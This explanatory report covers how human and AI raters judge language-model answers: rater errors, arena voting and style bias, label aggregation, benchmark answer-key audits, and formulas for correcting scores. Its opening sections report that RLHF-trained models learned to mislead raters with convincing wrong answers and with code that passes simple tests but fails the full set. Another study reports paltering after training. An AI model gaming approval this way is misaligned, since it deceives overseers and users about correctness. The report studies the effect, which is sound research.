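After each kind of training, raters' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first reading setup, raters ended up giving the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

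Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training (558 seconds against 540). Most raters, between 71% and 90% depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people didn't cause the change.

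Wen and colleagues compared wrong answers from before and after training. Before training, the quotations that the reading model invented were sometimes irrelevant, or its argument switched from one answer to the other. After training, its evidence fitted its answer and its argument stayed on one side. Programs written after training were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that raters wrote. One passed four of these tests and completely convinced its rater, but failed about three-quarters of the full set of tests.

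### Was the training realistic?

Wen's team presented these effects as a by-product of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment.

They found that the code had cut the passages so short during training that the remaining text didn't contain the answer in about 86–88% of cases, according to GPT-4o. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. That left a plausible argument as the main thing to reward. In the reruns, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

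Chandna and colleagues then repaired one setup, the reading task with the arena-based reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. When they used the newer model but kept the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

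The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen's team replied that they had set the limits deliberately, since real raters can't check long documents either. Chandna's team objects that the paper didn't mention the limits.

This criticism weakens the claim about training more than the claim about raters. The raters had the whole passage, and they accepted well-defended wrong answers much more often than badly defended ones, regardless of how the model had learned to write them. But the 24-point increase is a poor estimate of what normal training does. Chandna's team didn't repeat the human test on the repaired model, so its remaining errors could be easier or harder to spot.

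A control experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the reward matters. When they rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, false acceptances increased much less.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating. In an online marketplace scenario, training also increased the model's use of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Satisfaction ratings don't measure correctness, so this is evidence about training rather than about how well people detect errors.

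### Would more time or better raters help?

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability, so the evidence about their effects is indirect. More time should help with the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from people with no time limit, so unhurried readers can evidently find the right answer, at least when no one is arguing for the wrong one.

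Extra time would help raters less on the programming task if they spent it writing additional simple tests. They would need tests with large or awkward inputs, which take skill to write. A reference solution or a ready-made set of tests would probably help more than a longer time limit.

Modest screening of raters isn't enough. Wen's team had already dropped 10 of 45 candidates for the reading task, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and 10 of 20 for the programming task.

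Checking tools may help more. Findeis and colleagues planted errors in long factual answers and found that AI graders with access to such tools picked the better answer more often than the study's human raters did. The grader's instructions also made a large difference. GPT-4o without tools agreed with the answer key 63% of the time when asked only for the better answer, and 78% with a longer prompt that, among other things, told it to write its own answer first. Human raters might also resist a persuasive argument better if they wrote down their own answer before reading it, which a team could test cheaply.

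### One claim in six wordings

Assertive texts may differ from cautious ones in what they claim as well as in tone. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried to change only the tone. They built FrameRef, a large collection of claims based on Wikipedia, and had an AI model rewrite each claim in five styles. One rewrite reads "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas". Others cite an unnamed authority, use emotional or sensational language, or associate the claim with prestige. A second AI model checked that each version still made the same claim.

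In a test on people, 120 participants each judged 20 claims from memory. The claims came from a set of 40, half of them false, each written in all six wordings. Participants accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. Wording made a statistically significant difference to how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but not true ones (p = 0.23).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. One significant and one non-significant result don't establish that wording matters more for false claims than for true ones. To show that, the researchers would need to compare the two effects directly. The test also treats all the judgements as independent, although it covered only 20 false claims and each participant judged several of them. Allowing for this could easily push the p-value of 0.038 above the usual threshold of 0.05.

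The results don't support a simple rule that authoritative claims are more convincing. Participants who said they knew the topic well accepted false claims significantly more than half the time when the wording was plain, emotional or prestigious, but not when the claims cited an authority.

Participants in de Lima and colleagues' study were better at accepting true claims than at rejecting false ones, and this gap grew from 10 percentage points on unfamiliar topics to 53 on familiar ones. They were also much more confident on familiar topics. A team that picks raters by asking how well they know a subject may therefore get people who accept errors with more confidence. However, participants weren't allowed to look anything up, and raters who check sources may be less likely to accept errors.

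### What a preference vote records

Many of the best-known AI rankings come from voting arenas, where users vote for one of two unnamed systems without being asked whether either answer is correct. The operator then turns thousands of these votes into a ranking, although most pairs of systems have been compared only a few times or not at all.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives every system a strength, *s*, and assumes:

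chance that A beats B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose three systems answer the question about the smashed mirror. System A tells the story about the glass company, system B says you only get broken glass, and system C says "seven years". A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, so A must be three times as strong as B. B beats C in 60 of 90 votes, so B is twice as strong as C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 2 and A's is 6. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 of votes, or 86%, even if nobody has compared the two.

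Arenas usually convert strengths to a scale where a tenfold difference equals 400 points. A would then be 191 points ahead of B, and B would be 120 points ahead of C.

The false answer ranked above the true one because voters enjoyed its story. The calculation is still right, because it estimates which answer voters will choose. No point on the scale means "correct", since the predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths. If every system started making twice as many mistakes and voters went on choosing as before, no rating would change.

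### What people disagree about when they vote

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which people compared pairs of AI responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

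The researchers then sorted samples of these splits by cause, by hand. One split can have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
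| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither the voters who prefer the longer response nor those who prefer the shorter one are making a mistake.

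Factual errors play a part in only a minority of these disagreements, but the sample can't show how often raters overlook errors, because it leaves out any pair where all four raters preferred a false answer. The researchers also interpreted the causes themselves. When three of them sorted the same examples independently, their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was just under 0.6.

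Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters' scores for correctness matched their scores for overall quality almost perfectly. This could mean that raters care about correctness above all, or that a general impression determines both scores, as seems to have happened with Hosking's mismatched texts. Researchers would need to check the answers against the facts to tell which explanation is right.

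### Bold text and the French leaderboard

The most detailed recent evidence on style comes from Compar:IA, a voting arena that the French government runs. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with measures of style:

log-odds that A beats B = rating of A − rating of B + sum of (weight × difference in each style feature)

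The weights show how votes vary with style after allowing for which models wrote the answers. The ratings show how much of each model's advantage remains after the formula accounts for style.

| An answer with more of this than its rival (by one standard deviation) | Change in its odds of winning | Chance of winning between otherwise equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
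| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect is small for a single vote, but many models have similar ratings, so together they add up to large changes in rank. With every style measure included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The estimates for separate features are less certain than they look, because long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. When the researchers considered formatting alone, bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by about 20%, but this fell to 11% once they also accounted for length and language.

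Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning the vote by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. People who keep talking to a chatbot may read more carefully, or they may ask different kinds of questions.

This doesn't prove that bold text wins votes, because a better model may also organise its answers better. In that case, removing the effect of style also removes some of the quality. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance. The ranking adjusted for formatting correlated at 0.70, and the one adjusted for everything at 0.64. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance, but the adjustment clearly didn't bring the ranking closer to measured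 ability. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

People may favour formatting less than AI graders do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of responses and chose the one with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) in 57% of their verdicts. Four of five AI graders chose it almost every time. The paper's first author gave half of the 60 human verdicts, and with so few verdicts, 57% is compatible with no preference. It is also close to the modest effects in the French votes.

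### Scores and choices can disagree

People often judge the same answers differently when they score each one separately than when they vote between them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The researchers converted both sets of scores into preferences, and these didn't match in 58% of 500 comparisons. Not every mismatch is a reversal, because one format may produce a tie where the other produces a winner. Even so, random scoring would produce mismatches only 67% of the time if wins, losses and ties were equally common.

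Studies disagree on whether graders should choose between two answers or score each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI graders on answers with an added distracting feature, such as an assertive tone. The graders changed their judgement in 35% of cases when choosing between two answers, compared with 9% when scoring each one separately. This favours separate scores, at least for AI graders.

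In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with 51 lawyers. They told an AI model to produce excellent, good and intermediate work on 30 legal tasks. The lawyers either chose between two documents or scored each one against an expert's checklist. The ranking from the choices correlated with the intended ranking at 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the checklist scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

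These two correlations exaggerate the difference between individual judgements, because the researchers pooled about 17 choices for each comparison before working out the order. Pooling turns a small advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. Individual choices favoured the better document 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for individual checklist scores.

Length seems to explain much of the remaining gap. The documents meant to be better were also longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the lengths reversed. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If this applied to all the choices, the lawyers would have favoured the better document only about 56% of the time for reasons unrelated to length, barely better than the checklists. The lawyers may have been right to value length, since thorough legal work often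 takes more words.

The two studies are compatible if direct comparison makes people and AI graders more sensitive to every difference between two answers, whether or not it matters. Comparison would then help them when the better answer also looks better, and mislead them when a wrong answer is more polished. Neither study tested human judgements of factual correctness, so neither shows which format is better for that.

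### What preference votes can support

Defenders of preference votes can point out that people ask questions because they want to use the answers. A correct answer that nobody can follow is of little use, and a user is entitled to prefer a clear layout or a shorter reply. The raters in Hosking's study were asked how happy they would be with a response, so on this view they didn't fail by giving factual errors little weight.

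This defence fully supports the claim that people like one system's answers more than another's, for users and questions like those in the arena. It somewhat supports the claim that a system with a much higher rating is also more capable, because the French ranking correlates with benchmark results. But that correlation covers models of very different ability, so it is little help in judging which of two leading systems is better. It also doesn't measure how often the answers people voted for were true, only how well the systems performed on benchmarks.

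Votes are much weaker evidence that a particular answer is correct. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, people's preferences, when they had one, matched the automatic correctness score only 72% of the time. Findeis's raters did about as well on answers with planted errors. More votes would cancel out random mistakes, but not a shared preference for the better-written answer.

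The defence doesn't support using votes to show that a system has become more accurate after its developers trained it on votes. The training may have made its answers more accurate, or just more appealing to voters. Developers can find out by checking a sample of its answers against the facts before and after training, as Wen's team did.

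## How are ratings combined, and how are wrong labels found?

Most teams combine several raters' verdicts into one label by majority vote. This removes many isolated mistakes but keeps any mistake that most of the raters share. Statistical methods can improve on a plain vote by giving accurate raters more weight, but they also rely on raters making mistakes independently. Teams have to audit the finished labels to find the errors that remain.

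### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three raters judge an answer, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and with five such raters it is right 94.2% of the time.

Now suppose that on one answer in ten, every rater believes the same falsehood, such as the superstition about mirrors. They do well enough on the other answers to stay at 80% accuracy overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, which is only slightly worse. But the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many raters the team adds.

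Majority voting increases the error rate when raters are wrong more often than right. The highest error rate in Wen and colleagues' reading task was 58.5%. If three raters each had that chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority verdict would be wrong about 63% of the time.

### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. A team that knew each rater's accuracy could do better. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the raters' accuracy and the right answers together, without knowing the right answers beforehand. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may record the same fact differently.

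Suppose Carla, Dev and Eli each judge the same 100 answers, half of which are correct. Carla is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, but the team doesn't know this. It sees only the verdicts, which would typically look like this:

| Verdicts | Answers |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| Carla disagrees with the other two | 18 |
| Dev disagrees with the other two | 24 |
| Eli disagrees with the other two | 24 |

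The Dawid-Skene method then runs in a loop. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, engagement and similar states, sets out this loop in four steps. For simplicity, we assume that each rater is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones.

1. Guess the true labels, here by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate from those labels. Carla matches the majority on 82 answers, and Dev and Eli on 76 each, so their estimated error rates are 18%, 24% and 24%.
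3. Update the labels using those rates. On the 18 answers where Carla stands alone, the estimated chance that she is right rises from 0 to 31%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In this example, the chance that Carla is right when she disagrees with the other two raters rises to 41% on the next update and passes 50% on the sixth. It settles at 80%, with the raters' estimated accuracies at 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure" in their abstract.

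The method can pick out Carla by comparing how often the raters agree. She agrees with Dev and with Eli on 58 answers each, but Dev and Eli agree on only 52, barely more than expected by chance. Most likely, Carla is usually right and the other two are often guessing.

The final 80% is easy to check by hand. Carla says an answer is correct, and Dev and Eli say it is incorrect. If the answer is correct, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is incorrect, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With even odds beforehand, the probability that the answer is correct is:

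0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

The method therefore accepts an answer that the majority rejected. The result also depends on how often the system under test is right. If it were right only 20% of the time, the same three verdicts would give the answer exactly a 50% chance of being correct.

The full method gives each rater separate error rates for right and wrong answers, which helps with lenient raters. If a rater accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an acceptance raises the odds that the answer is right by a factor of only about 1.6, but a rejection lowers them by a factor of eight. A majority vote would give both verdicts equal weight.

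*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling text with several AI models, recommends Dawid-Skene when the labellers have different patterns of error. If they all make the same kinds of error at the same rates, weighting them helps little.

### What goes wrong when raters share a bias

The method assumes that raters label independently of one another and of the particular item. *SURF* (2020), a paper on learning from busy users' corrections, states this assumption. It implies that once we know an answer is wrong, learning that Dev marked it correct should not change our estimate of how likely Eli was to do the same.

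Suppose Dev and Eli secretly consult the same chatbot and always give its verdict, which is right 60% of the time. They now agree on all 100 answers, and Carla agrees with them on 58. Dawid-Skene estimates that Dev and Eli never make mistakes and that Carla is right 58% of the time. It reports its labels as certain, but they are right only 60% of the time, no better than a majority vote and worse than Carla's verdicts alone, which are right 90% of the time.

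A shared superstition has the same effect on the items it touches, because the method reads agreement as evidence of accuracy. It also treats a rater as equally accurate on easy and hard items. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model takes no account of difficulty. A 2009 extension called GLAD adds it:

chance that a rater is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

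In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an ease of 2, but only 60% of the time on one with an ease of 0.2. For a rater with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 73% and 52%. All raters are closer to guessing on hard items, so GLAD gives their verdicts on those items less weight.

It still can't detect an item that misleads everyone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* allows ease to be negative, which would describe a question that good raters get wrong more often than poor ones. But the verdicts on such a question look the same as those on an easy question with the opposite answer. To tell them apart, the team needs outside evidence, such as items whose answers it has checked against good sources. These items help only if they include the kind of question on which the raters share a false belief.

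### More answers or more raters?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 answers, or five people rate each of 200. The best way to divide the ratings depends on what the team wants to learn.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues studied this choice in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by repeatedly resampling three existing datasets. They simulated one AI system whose verdicts followed the same distribution as people's, and a worse one that differed only in having some responses randomly changed. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed which system was worse. The table gives results for two of the datasets, with 30% of the worse system's responses changed.

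| Ratings of | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | The most common verdict | 5,000 | 40 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | The whole spread of verdicts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity of online comments | The most common verdict | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity of online comments | The whole spread of verdicts | 1,000 | 20 |

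Comparing the whole spread of verdicts requires many raters per item, because three people can't show whether opinion is split 60–40 or 80–20. One rater per item is sometimes enough to compare only the most common verdict.

The study's main advance is keeping track of which rater gave which ratings. Someone who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next, so 20 ratings from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. In the toxicity data, the same raters judged comments in batches of 20. Ignoring this would have made 500 ratings seem enough to compare the most common verdicts, when the test needed 2,500.

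Earlier studies treated ratings of different items as unrelated, so their estimates may be too low. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that even with 1,000 items, one of its measures needed at least 25 raters per item. Adding raters helped that measure more than adding items did, but the opposite was true for another measure. Pandita and colleagues report that their earlier study of five datasets also found more benefit from adding raters, and that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten.

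*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reached a different conclusion using dialogues labelled for emotion. It measured how well a few people's labels predict the rest of a panel's. A second additional label on the same item improved the predictions 32–38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14.

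None of these results transfers directly to factual correctness. Pandita's team used data on safety, toxicity and offensiveness, where the spread of opinion may be what a developer wants to measure. The simulation also favours using few items, because it scatters the worse system's faults at random across all items. Real systems get particular questions wrong. With 100 raters per item, the budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations, and a test of ten questions could easily miss those errors.

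For a factual score, simple statistics gives a clearer answer. If *k* people rate each answer and the score is the average of all the ratings, then:

variance of the score = (*k* × variance between answers + variance from rater mistakes) / total ratings

For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance of the score is lowest when each answer is rated once (*k* = 1). Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and raters make random mistakes 10% of the time. The standard error of the score is 1.4 percentage points with one rating on each of 1,000 answers, and 2.5 points with five ratings on each of 200 answers.

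This assumes that extra questions cost nothing, and it applies only to the precision of the score. Extra raters are worth paying for when each label has to be right, as in an answer key. A good compromise is to have one person rate most of the answers and several people rate a random subset, which also shows how much the raters agree.

### Searching finished labels for mistakes

Errors remain even in widely used answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found them in 15 tests. In one item from a set of arithmetic problems, Jake brings six balloons to the park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, but the key lists nine instead of six.

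Checking every label by hand is slow, so auditors often use AI models to pick out suspicious ones. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers* with 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example has a document, a statement, and a human label for whether the document supports the statement.

Four large AI models judged every example, and at least one disagreed with the human label on about 40%. Three AI judges then examined the dissenting model's reasoning for completeness, logic and soundness. If any judge objected, the original label stood. This left 344 examples, about a fifth of the total, for people to check.

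Two of the researchers read each of these examples and recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable. They agreed on only 52.4% at first, so the team rechecked 171 of the disagreements to rule out slips. Each example took about four minutes, so reading all 344 took roughly 23 hours per person, compared with 117 hours for the whole collection.

| Conclusion | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
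|---|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The AI model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Many ambiguous examples depended on what the reader could be expected to know. In one, a rater had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, which the document didn't say. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the document still supported the statement.

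The 16% of examples with wrong or ambiguous labels isn't an error rate for the 14 original datasets. Before the audit, the team used an AI model to remove statements that nobody could verify, which cut about 42% of the examples. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they also didn't check the labels that the models accepted.

#### Did the corrections change the ranking?

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the order of four of the nine fact-checking models. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth, and three larger models each rose by one place. These four had originally scored within four points of one another.

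The audit's method may explain some of MiniCheck's fall. An example could count as mislabelled or ambiguous only if a large general-purpose model had contradicted its label. Other large models probably contradict many of the same labels, so correcting or removing those examples raises their scores. The ranking excluded the four models that had flagged examples, but it still included closely related models.

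The scores on the ambiguous examples support this explanation. OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 on them and MiniCheck had 30.9, while random guessing would score somewhere near 50. Selecting examples on which similar models had contradicted the label would push scores that far below guessing. Seo's team suggests that different datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, but that alone would be unlikely to have such a large effect.

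### Two audited answer keys

SimpleQA lost 77% of its questions on the way to becoming SimpleQA Verified, but this doesn't mean that 77% were faulty. Haas and colleagues removed most of them for other reasons:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Same source as another question, or very similar wording | 1,662 |
| The source's website restricts use by AI developers | 809 |
| Too many questions on one topic or with one type of answer | 637 |
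| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

Only the 145 are evidence about whether the key was right. Haas's team looked for conflicts using the original sources and AI models with web search. For 44 of the 145, the answer was a number, and the sources gave values that differed from the key by more than 5%.

An answer key can also be too exact. After the removals, the team accepted a range of values for numerical answers, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. This raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. Removing the 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions had raised it by 2.5 points.

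Some teams instead compare labels from different sources before releasing a benchmark. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, had separate crowdsourcing platforms validate 1,501 questions and dropped 338 (23%).

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they made it. Contributors could submit a question only if leading AI models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

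This rule makes the test hard, but it also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these produced questions that the models failed. If 5% of the 70,000 had a wrong key and the models failed all of those, 27% of the 13,000 would have a wrong key. Experts reviewed the questions afterwards, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

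The organisers later had students from leading American universities fully solve samples of 200 questions. After revisions, the organisers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading. The organisers' own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found disagreement on about 18%.

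Much of the gap between 18% and 29% depends on how many experts must object before a question is flagged. If one objection is enough, the organisers' 18% becomes 25%. The organisers argue for several reviewers because one sometimes knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. This is a good reason for experts to discuss a disputed question instead of voting on it.

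The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts checked each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs to faulty questions. The audit passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

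The 1,143 revisions overstate the number of wrong answer keys because they include questions where only the written solution needed fixing. The published scores allow a better estimate. For most models, the gain on the full test was about 26% as large as the gain on questions whose wording or answer changed. This implies that the audit changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the questions, though some of these changes only repaired notation.

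| Model | Original score | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The scores rose by about 8 to 12 points, but the order didn't change, apart from breaking a tie.

### What AI-led audits miss

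A model that checks labels against its own answers can't find mistakes it would make itself. If the answer key and all the models share a misconception, the wrong label goes undetected. Zhai and colleagues therefore don't treat agreement between models as proof that an answer is correct. When strong models all fail a question, they use that only as a reason for experts to review it again.

Seo's team had people check 344 examples, and nobody reread the other 1,405. Based on preliminary experiments, the researchers expected few errors in the unflagged examples. Checking a random sample of these would give a firmer estimate. Even if a sample of 100 had no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That would mean up to 42 more wrong labels, over a third as many as the audit found.

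The models also determine which kinds of error are found. In the news summaries from AggreFact-CNN, one of Seo's sources, "unsupported" labels fell from 47 to 21 and "supported" labels rose from 47 to 62, so most of the corrected labels had been too strict. The audit behind the averaging-bias study, described earlier, checked only summaries that people had labelled faithful, so the wrong labels it found in the same source were too lenient.

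Reviewers may also defer to the model, as people did in the fact-checking experiment described earlier. The researchers in Seo's study judged whether a model's argument was sound instead of judging the example afresh. They rejected 68 of the arguments, so they didn't approve everything, but recording their own verdicts before reading the arguments would have been safer.

An audit can even replace a defensible answer. In one technique, a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. A question in Humanity's Last Exam was how often the larger model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because rounding in the hardware makes the two runs differ. Zhai's team changed this to always, which is correct in theory.

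An engineer who had run this check might well prefer the original answer. The organisers deliberately included questions based on hands-on research, and they warn that outside reviewers often can't confirm such answers from published work. If the question doesn't specify theory or practice, it needs rewriting, because changing the answer key alone won't resolve the ambiguity.

### When to keep the disagreement

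Some researchers argue that teams shouldn't reduce ratings to a single label. If raters split 60–40 on whether a joke is offensive, that split describes how people react, and a majority vote would discard the views of the 40%. Pandita and colleagues note that averaging three to five ratings treats this variation as noise.

For factual questions, the argument depends on why people disagree. If most raters think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the split in their verdicts shows how common the mistake is. That could help a team choose its raters, but it doesn't make "Philadelphia" partly correct. A system that matched the spread of those verdicts would reproduce the misconception.

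Disagreement should stay in the data when the question has more than one reasonable reading. For the question about *City of God*, the label should record both films and the right answer for each. Disagreement should also stay when experts have seen the same evidence and still disagree about what it shows.

A team can often tell these cases apart by asking the raters again with a more precise question and a good source. If the disagreement disappears once they see the source, some of them had the fact wrong, and one label is enough. If it disappears only with the more precise question, the original wording was ambiguous. If it persists, the team should mark the item as unsettled and leave it out of any score that needs a single right answer. Zhai's team did something similar with its 689 uncertain questions, recording why each was in doubt and what kind of expert could resolve it.

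Even when a question has one right answer, a team should publish the individual ratings alongside the final label, with an anonymous code for each rater. Public datasets often leave these codes out, as Pandita and colleagues found when looking for data to study. Without them, nobody can later run Dawid-Skene, find that two raters always gave the same verdict, or remove the work of a rater who turns out to have used a chatbot.

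## How much do rating errors distort the scores of AI systems?

Rating errors can shift a system's score by ten points or more, and they can rank the worse of two systems higher. The shift depends on how often raters accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A team that knows both rates can calculate the true score, but measuring the rates well can take thousands of carefully checked answers.

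### From true share to measured score

A system's score is the share of its answers that raters mark as correct. That share combines right answers that raters accepted with wrong answers that they accepted too:

score = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Here *t* is the true share of right answers, *a* is the rate at which raters accept right answers, and *f* is the rate at which they accept wrong ones. If system A is right on 60% of questions, and raters accept 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, it scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 65%.

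When raters make the same errors on two systems, subtracting one score from the other gives:

gap in scores = gap in true shares × (*a* − *f*)

With the rates above, the multiplier is 0.75. A system that is right on 58% of questions would score 63.5%, so A's two-point lead would shrink to 1.5 points. A team would need about 1.7 times as many answers to detect the smaller lead.

The order of the systems can change if raters' error rates differ between them. Suppose system B is right on 58% of questions, but its wrong answers are more convincing and raters accept 38% of them.

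| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 58% |
| Right and accepted | 57.0% | 55.1% |
| Wrong but accepted | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Score | 65.0% | 71.1% |

B now leads by six points, 71% to 65%. The 18-point difference in false acceptance is about what Wen and colleagues found when they trained a programming model to win approval. A much smaller difference would still put B ahead, since it overtakes A once raters accept about 24% of its wrong answers. More ratings of the same kind would make the two scores more precise but would not correct them.

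Errors also distort the score of a single system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider an automatic grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overrates any system that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any that is right more often, because a more accurate system gives the grader fewer wrong answers to accept and more right answers to reject.

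A grader can agree with people on most answers and still distort a system's score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader's ratings of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human ratings. The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but it accepted only 62.1% of them, while people accepted 72.0%. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, for example one that was consistent with the facts but left something out. If the grader made errors at the same rates on other systems, a system that people rated 90% correct would score 13 percentage points lower, and one they rated 40% correct would score only four points lower.

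### Working back to the true score

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

*t* = (score − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. It gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60% for A and (0.711 − 0.38) / 0.57 = 58% for B.

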